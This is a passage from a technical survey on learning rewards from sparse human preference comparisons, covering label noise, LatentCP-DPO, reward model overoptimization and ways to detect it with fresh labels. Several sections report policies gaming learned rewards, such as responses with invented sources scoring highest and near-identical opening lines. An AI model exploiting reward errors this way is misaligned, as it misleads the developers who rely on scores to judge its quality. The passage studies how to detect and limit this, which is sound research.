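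Calibration also compares the model with labels, not with what people would prefer on careful reflection. Suppose the first response is truly better in 90% of a group's pairs, and annotators independently choose the wrong response 20% of the time. Annotators then choose the first response 74% of the time, and a majority vote among three annotators raises this only to 82%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that neither larger samples nor majority votes remove this bias in general.

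The calculation assumes that each pair has one correct answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports an argument that the usual measure of calibration error is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because no single label is correct. The paper still uses the measure, with a randomly chosen annotator's label as the target. This target suits a reward model meant to predict annotators' choices, but it does not distinguish a careless choice from a considered minority view.

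Even a second label does not always distinguish real disagreement from noise. If 70% of people always prefer the longer response and 30% always prefer the shorter one, two annotators chosen at random agree 58% of the time. They would agree equally often if every annotator independently chose the longer response with 70% probability. Asking the same person twice would distinguish the two cases. So would recording who gave each label, because in the first case each annotator would consistently choose either longer or shorter responses across prompts. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) describes separating real disagreement from noise, such as careless or dishonest annotation, as an important challenge, and recommends collecting several annotations per item, at least for a small test set.

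### Testing the Bradley-Terry model

With one pair per prompt and no restriction on the rewards, the Bradley-Terry model fits any preferences, because some reward difference matches each win probability. The model becomes testable with three responses to the same prompt. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each reward difference is about 1, so the difference between A and C is about 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. The test needs comparisons of all three pairs, because some set of rewards always fits the results for A against B and B against C.

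Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, develop a test of whether data fit that model, given N items and k comparisons per pair. When the data include every pair, the smallest deviation from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√(Nk), so a few labels per pair are enough if there are many items. But their analysis requires a connected comparison graph, which single-comparison data do not provide.

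Cycles can go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose every prompt has a cycle of 60% preferences like the one described earlier, and nothing in the texts predicts which way it runs. If a developer labels one random pair per prompt, the labels look like coin flips, as they would if all three responses were equally good.

Labelling each of the three pairs once would still give some evidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three independent labels form a cycle at most 25% of the time, whatever the rewards. With the 60% preferences above, they form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Detecting this excess over 25% at two standard errors would take more than 800 prompts. With 90% preferences, they form a cycle 73% of the time, so about a dozen prompts would usually be enough. Asking an annotator to rank the three responses would not work, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

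A single label per prompt can reveal preference cycles that follow features recurring across prompts. Suppose people prefer formal answers to chatty ones, chatty to terse, and terse to formal. Comparisons on different prompts would together show this cycle, and a model that predicts the winner directly from both responses would do better on held-out labels than any model that scores each response separately.

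### From label sets to reward sets

Conformal prediction builds sets that contain a future observation with a chosen probability. It works for labels because a developer can check the predictions against held-out labels. In *Beyond Prediction*, Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) extend it to quantities that nobody observes, such as the underlying risk of wildfire in a place where only the number of fires is known. They note that valid sets for a hidden quantity are impossible without additional structure, so their method, LatentCP, assumes a known formula for the probability of each observation given the hidden quantity.

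Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this method to preference data, with the reward difference as the hidden quantity and the Bradley-Terry model as the formula. For pairwise comparisons, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the labelled comparisons in two. Train a pilot policy on one part with DPO.
2. For each comparison in the other part, record how improbable the pilot policy considered the observed label. Choose a threshold that about a fraction 1 − γ of these scores do not exceed.
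3. For a new pair, form a prediction set from the labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold. The set may contain one label, both or neither. It contains the true label with probability at least 1 − γ.
4. Keep every reward difference under which the prediction set has a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε = γ/α. An empty prediction set imposes no restriction.
5. Train the final policy on unlabelled prompts and response pairs. For each pair, judge the policy by its worst expected log-likelihood over the reward differences kept in step 4.

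The reward sets contain the true difference with probability at least 1 − α, because the true label falls outside its prediction set with probability at most γ on average. If that probability exceeded γ/α on more than a fraction α of pairs, the average would exceed γ.

With α = 0.30 and γ = 0.04, as in one of the team's experiments, ε is 0.13. If the prediction set contains only the first response, the reward set contains every difference of at least log(0.26/0.04) = 1.87, which corresponds to win probabilities from 87% to 100%. If the prediction set contains both responses, the reward set contains every possible difference. The range of win probabilities always extends to 0 or 1, as we would expect from Barber's theorem. The Bradley-Terry assumption does not narrow this range, because it allows a single pair to have any win probability.

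The resulting training objective is close to label smoothing. When the prediction set contains one label and the policy already favours it, the objective equals

(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z),

where z is the reward difference implied by the policy, in favour of that label. This is the loss for a smoothed label of 1 − ε, with the sign reversed because training maximizes it. The best win probability is therefore 87% in the example. When the prediction set contains both labels, the best value of z is zero. LatentCP-DPO in effect assigns smoothed labels to unlabelled pairs and teaches the policy to be neutral where the pilot policy is unsure.

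### What the LatentCP-DPO guarantee assumes

The coverage guarantee requires that new pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the true label probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the chance that a reward set misses the true difference can rise from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). Coverage is averaged over pairs, so at α = 0.30 the guarantee would still hold if the reward sets were wrong on every brevity prompt.

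The bound on suboptimality also assumes bounded reward differences, a policy class of limited complexity, and good coverage of the best policy's responses. Liu and colleagues measure suboptimality with the KL penalty included. Their bound has one term for the limits of the policy class, one for conformal uncertainty, and one of order d/m, where d is the complexity of the policy class and m is the number of unlabelled pairs. More unlabelled pairs reduce only the last term.

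A lower bound shows that part of the remaining loss is real. In the worst case, the loss is at least of order

d/m + (1 − 2ε)²(γ + 1/n_cal),

where n_cal is the number of calibration labels. The second term does not depend on m, and more calibration labels cannot bring it below a multiple of γ.

An example with one prompt and two responses shows where this bias comes from. The final policy's reward difference can only be −c, 0 or c, where c is the smaller of log((1 − ε)/ε) and the maximum allowed difference. If the true difference is not one of these values, the policy is wrong at every sample size. In the noisy world, the true difference is 0.85 and c is 1.87. There, 30% of labels favour the shorter response, which is far more than γ = 4%. With a large calibration sample, every prediction set therefore contains both labels, and the final policy has no preference for longer responses. Ordinary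 DPO would estimate the difference correctly.

### Experiments with LatentCP-DPO

A simulation with Bradley-Terry labels shows the same plateau. As the number of unlabelled pairs grew from 128 to about a million, mean suboptimality fell from 0.00057 to 0.000027 and levelled off just above the limit set by the bias. The bias was small here, but the simulation used only 48 distinct inputs, with about 21 calibration labels each, and a one-parameter policy class that contained the best policy. Single-comparison data provide neither repeated labels for each input nor such a policy class.

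LatentCP-DPO predicted 59.7% of test labels correctly and DPO predicted 58.4%, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model on human comparisons from HelpSteer2. The difference is about the size of the sampling error on the 1,200 test pairs. Prediction sets with a target coverage of 90% contained the true label 89% of the time, but about two-thirds of them contained both labels and so gave no information about the preference.

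The team's main experiment tested its method on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, with six responses per prompt and an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Across coverage levels from 75% to 95%, its prediction sets contained an average of 372 of the 720 possible rankings, compared with 383 for DPO. This is a modest reduction of about 3%, and the sets still include about half of all rankings.

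LatentCP-DPO's clearest benefit was resistance to overfitting. Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the HelpSteer2 training labels and trained for up to 16 epochs. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. Stopping DPO at the fourth epoch would have achieved almost the same accuracy. The experiment also did not include ordinary label smoothing, which is the more natural comparison.

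Only simulations could test the reward sets. In simulations that assigned known rewards to Nectar responses and generated rankings from them, the sets contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time, above the guaranteed 70%. With real preferences, a developer can check how often the label sets are right, but inferring rewards from labels still depends on the assumed preference model.

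## Detecting overoptimization and distribution shift from sparse data

Held-out labels measure how well a reward model ranks responses like those in its training data, but policy training shifts the policy's responses away from that data. Overoptimization begins when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

### How selection finds errors

Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with the same variance. This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 2.5 above the mean. On average, half of this difference is true reward and half is error. The errors average zero over all responses, but the highest-scoring response usually has a positive error.

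Errors of this kind exaggerate the gain but don't reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that with normal rewards and independent normal errors, the expected true reward always rises with the score. It can fall only if the errors are worst among the top-scoring responses. In the earlier example, the 1% of responses with invented sources have the lowest true reward but the highest score. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has invented sources 15% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 300 has them 95% of the time. Selecting from more responses therefore raises the average score but lowers the average true reward.

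The score rises in both examples, so it does not distinguish them. Accuracy on the original held-out comparisons doesn't help either, because policy training changes neither the reward model nor those comparisons. Only fresh judgments of the new responses, from people or, in most experiments, from a gold reward, can show the fall.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 response pairs with it, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the winner. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels and optimized against the proxies.

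Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward R then followed two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy cancel them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

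More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not change with the amount of data according to a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Single human judgments are much noisier than these labels, so the threshold for human data could be higher. Four passes through a dataset gave no more gold reward than one, while a single pass through four times as much data gave substantially more.

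Adding a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

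### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how the peak depends on the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response in the pool suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap. The developer has M comparisons and can move the policy a KL divergence of at most K from a reference policy that ignores rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

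σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways:

1. A policy with KL budget K can concentrate on high-reward responses only to a limited degree. For normal rewards, this limits the gain to σ√(2K), however much the developer knows.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response. Even a policy that always found the best of the compared responses would gain at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

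Neither argument depends on how the developer fits the reward or how noisy the labels are. Together they imply that a KL budget above log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the ceiling on true reward, though it leaves more room to exploit errors. The ceiling depends heavily on p:

| Overlap p | KL supported at M = 300,000 | Best-of-N with the same KL | Largest possible gain | KL supported at M = 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
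| 0.001 | 6.4 nats | N ≈ 1,600 | 3.6σ | 8.7 nats |
| 0.00001 | 1.9 nats | N ≈ 18 | 2.0σ | 4.1 nats |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

These figures are upper limits, so a budget within them is not necessarily safe. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of similar order is achievable, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. That takes 8 million comparisons at p = 0.001 and 80 billion at p = 0.00001. Their construction also compares every pair within a small set of responses, which is the opposite of single-comparison data. If each response appears in only one comparison, then under this model we can learn at most whether it won or lost. A response that won a noiseless comparison has an expected reward 0.56σ above average, and more data of this kind can never raise the gain beyond that. The gain can keep growing with M only through features that responses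 share. The model can represent this only if each item in the pool stands for a kind of response that recurs across prompts.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data had 300 response pairs, with no response in more than one pair, for each of up to 1,000 prompts from Arena 140K. The team increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. Each proxy then selected among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, either by best-of-N or by reweighting the responses with the exponential formula for a KL penalty. For each M, the team recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of selection, and then fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such points. The table gives R², the share of variation that each fit explains, for the reweighting method:

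| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-N gave similar results, with an R² of 0.992 for √log M at 0.6 billion parameters. The noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ones.

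These results are strong evidence that returns diminish sharply as comparisons accumulate, but weaker evidence for √log M over log M. The two are almost linearly related over this range of M, and statistical tests could not distinguish them for the smallest proxy. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M for both larger proxies. The fit leaves a and b free and does not estimate p, so a developer cannot use it to determine how large a KL budget to allow. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

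Applying the result to single-comparison data is an extrapolation. At its largest, the experiment had 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, while a single-comparison dataset of the same size would cover 300,000 prompts. The wider range of prompts would probably help, but the experiment never varied the number of pairs per prompt, so it cannot show how much it would help or whether the curve would keep its shape.

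### How many fresh labels reveal a fall

Without a gold reward, a developer can track the policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which annotators prefer its response to one from a fixed opponent. One label per prompt is enough for this average. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ between two checkpoints, with a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of success, each checkpoint needs about

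n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels on separate random samples of prompts.

| Fall in win rate | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.45 on all prompts | 390 |
| 0.55 to 0.52 on all prompts | 4,300 |
| 0.55 to 0.25 on an unidentified 10% of prompts | 4,300 |
| 0.55 to 0.25 on an unidentified 1% of prompts | 430,000 |
| 0.55 to 0.25 on a known 1%, labelling only those prompts | 38 |

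If a model's win rate falls by 0.30 on 1% of prompts, its overall win rate falls by only 0.003. The number of labels needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this one takes more labels than most preference datasets contain. If the developer knows which prompts to check, about 38 labels are enough, one per prompt. Finding 38 such prompts in ordinary traffic would mean screening about 3,800, but screening needs no preference labels.

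A developer who suspects that some topic is failing, but doesn't know which, can still detect the failure with far fewer than 430,000 labels. Suppose the prompts divide into 100 equally common topics and the failure covers all of one topic. Testing every topic requires a stricter significance level, 0.05% instead of 5%, to keep false alarms rare. Each topic then needs about 90 labels, which makes 9,000 per checkpoint for all 100. This works only if the failure follows the chosen topics, because a failure spread thinly over all of them would be as hard to detect as before.

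Comparing the two checkpoints directly also takes fewer labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if every prompt has the same reward differences, a policy that wins 55% of comparisons against a fixed opponent should win about 53% against a policy that wins 52% against that opponent. Detecting this preference takes about 2,200 labels in total, compared with 8,600 when each policy's win rate against the fixed opponent is measured separately. Frequent checks, however, raise more false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

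The reward model's predictions can make each label more useful. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the true value of a best-of-N policy from one revealed reward per prompt. Its estimator combines predicted rewards with a correction based on the revealed ones, and its confidence intervals remained valid when the predictions contained errors. The realistic test used mathematics problems with known answers. A pairwise preference label provides less information than a revealed reward because it identifies only the winner.

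Overoptimization is much easier to monitor when the correct answers are known. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 responses from a training run against an answer key that the reward model never saw. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign of overoptimization. However, 100 steps is a short run, and this check can't be used on open-ended requests because they have no answer key.

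Some warning signs can be detected without labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking score distributions, disagreement between verifiers, and responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. The resulting policies did better in GPT-4 evaluations than those trained with a KL penalty. Such signals are most useful for choosing which responses to label, since an unusual response may be a real improvement.

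### Changes in prompts and changes in responses

Distribution shift can come from the prompts or the responses. Users may start asking for short answers more often, which changes the prompts. Policy training may make answers longer than any in the preference data, which changes the responses even if the prompts stay the same.

The developer can measure a shift in responses without labels by comparing the probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to the same text. This method doesn't work for a shift in prompts, because prompts come from users and the developer has no formula for how likely a prompt was before and after a change.

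To find out whether a change in prompts or in responses has lowered a reward model's accuracy, a developer can label four batches, one for each pairing of old or new prompts with responses from the old or new policy. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 labels per batch. Accuracy can also fall without the reward model getting worse, because annotators agree less when the new policy's responses are closer to each other in quality.

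Reward models can be sensitive to wording alone. *reWordBench* (2025) changed inputs in ways that kept their meaning. Changing only the answer format of mathematics problems lowered one model's ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Training reward models to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase made them more robust, even to kinds of changes not used in training.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models with implicit ones, which take their scores from a policy's own probabilities, as in DPO. In its mathematics experiment, accuracy changed as follows:

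| Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Responses with different wording | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Another domain | 56.3% | 51.7% |

New wording barely affected the explicit reward model but reduced the implicit one's accuracy to near chance. Both were close to chance in another domain, where both prompts and responses change. Across the paper's experiments, implicit models did at least as well as explicit ones in new domains, so their main weakness is sensitivity to wording. This weakness matters for policy training, which changes the wording of responses even when the prompts stay the same.

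A shift in prompts can also change what people want. On *RMGAP*, the earlier benchmark of how well reward models adapt to such changes, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranged from 65.9% on reasoning to 73.2% on safety. A change in the mix of prompts can therefore change the model's average accuracy even if its accuracy on each kind of prompt stays the same.

### How well test accuracy predicts the final policy

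Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how test accuracy relates to policy regret, the gold reward lost by optimizing a proxy instead of the gold reward. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each as the gold reward for the other nine. More accurate proxies generally led to less regret. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy more than best-of-n does.

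Policies trained on proxy reward models with similar accuracy differed widely in regret. Under strong selection, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but policy training depends most on errors among high-scoring responses. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs combined a highly ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were more predictive.

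Test prompts should also resemble the prompts on which the policy will be judged. Paraphrasing more of the test prompts made accuracy a worse predictor of regret under PPO, but had less effect for best-of-n. Drawing test responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help.

Collecting more responses per prompt in the test set has a limited benefit. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, but it required more judgments. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of pairwise judgments, extra responses per prompt gave no significant advantage for PPO and a quickly diminishing one for best-of-n. A test set with one pair per prompt is therefore a reasonable choice if the developer plans to use PPO.

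Later studies also find that accuracy predicts best-of-N performance better than it predicts the results of policy training. Scores on *RewardBench 2* strongly predict best-of-N performance, but RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and reward model come from the same model family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. If the accurate model gives the policy's typical responses nearly equal scores, those scores provide little training signal.

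*R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between label accuracy and RLHF performance for reward models that write out their reasoning. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely. A measure that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with RLHF performance. Downstream performance is even harder to predict when preferences depend on the individual user. The best benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

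More training on comparisons can improve a judge's accuracy but worsen the policy it produces. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps produced a better policy than a later, more accurate checkpoint. In the same experiments, one run had a high gold rating even though 94% of its best policy checkpoint's outputs began with the same line. A gold reward model can fail to penalize repetition that people would notice, so a rising gold score does not rule out overoptimization either.

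### What ensembles can and cannot detect

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. If J models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. At ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise this number above two.

Choosing from more responses makes the remaining errors inflate the winner's score more. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how much the highest-scoring of N responses is overrated. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the bound is √(2v log N), where v limits the spread of the averaged error. This term grows by 58% as N rises from 16 to 1,000.

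Disagreement between reward models is a limited warning sign because it reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose every model overrates answers with invented sources by 3 points. The models agree, and their scores are the same as they would be if those answers were 3 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot identify a shared error that varies between responses. Reward models trained on the same single-comparison data are likely to share many such errors.

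Identifying errors that all the models share requires an outside measure of quality, such as fresh human labels. One noisy measure is not enough to estimate their size, because its own noise looks like a shared error. Two measures with independent errors solve this problem, for the same reason that two labels on one pair can separate model error from label noise.

### Reweighting old comparisons

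A developer who cannot collect new labels can give more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each comparison's loss by

w = π(y⁺ | x)π(y⁻ | x) / (πref(y⁺ | x)πref(y⁻ | x)).

The weights make the expected loss equal to the loss on pairs from the current policy π. They help when the reward model cannot fit people's preferences everywhere, because they improve the fit on the responses the policy now gives. They correct for changes in the responses but not in the prompts.

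Importance weights cannot add information about responses that are rare in the data, and they make the estimate noisier. For a best-of-16 policy, 100,000 fully weighted comparisons would give an estimate about as precise as 1,500 unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted only about 1.4% more.

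On a summarization task, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. Much of the gain came from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from a recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, PPO's win rate was 59.6%, and changing only the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. The evidence for reweighting itself is modest, because the weights were nearly equal and win rates differed by two or three points between runs.

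*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels, by continually adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy. In its experiments, this made PPO training faster and improved the true reward. Like reweighting, this can make better use of old judgments but cannot show what people think of a new kind of response.

### Collecting fresh labels during training

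Fresh labels on the current policy's responses provide that missing information, and in Kim and colleagues' theory they are preferable to more labels on old responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used a gold reward model to label new response pairs for 1,000 instructions, then retrained the learned reward model, followed by the policy.

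In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL. The gains shrank after the third round, and every design the team used still showed some overoptimization. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million, so larger models may behave differently.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round or a sample of the same size from all rounds. In such samples, it made little difference whether prompts could repeat or each appeared exactly once. The total amount of data thus mattered more than whether prompts repeated, which is encouraging for datasets that compare each prompt only once. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were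 small, but it helped more with larger reward models.

Fresh labels did not reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was most reliable, though it limits how far the policy can improve. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping early when continuing from an earlier policy, which requires detecting the decline while it is still small, and small declines take more labels to detect.
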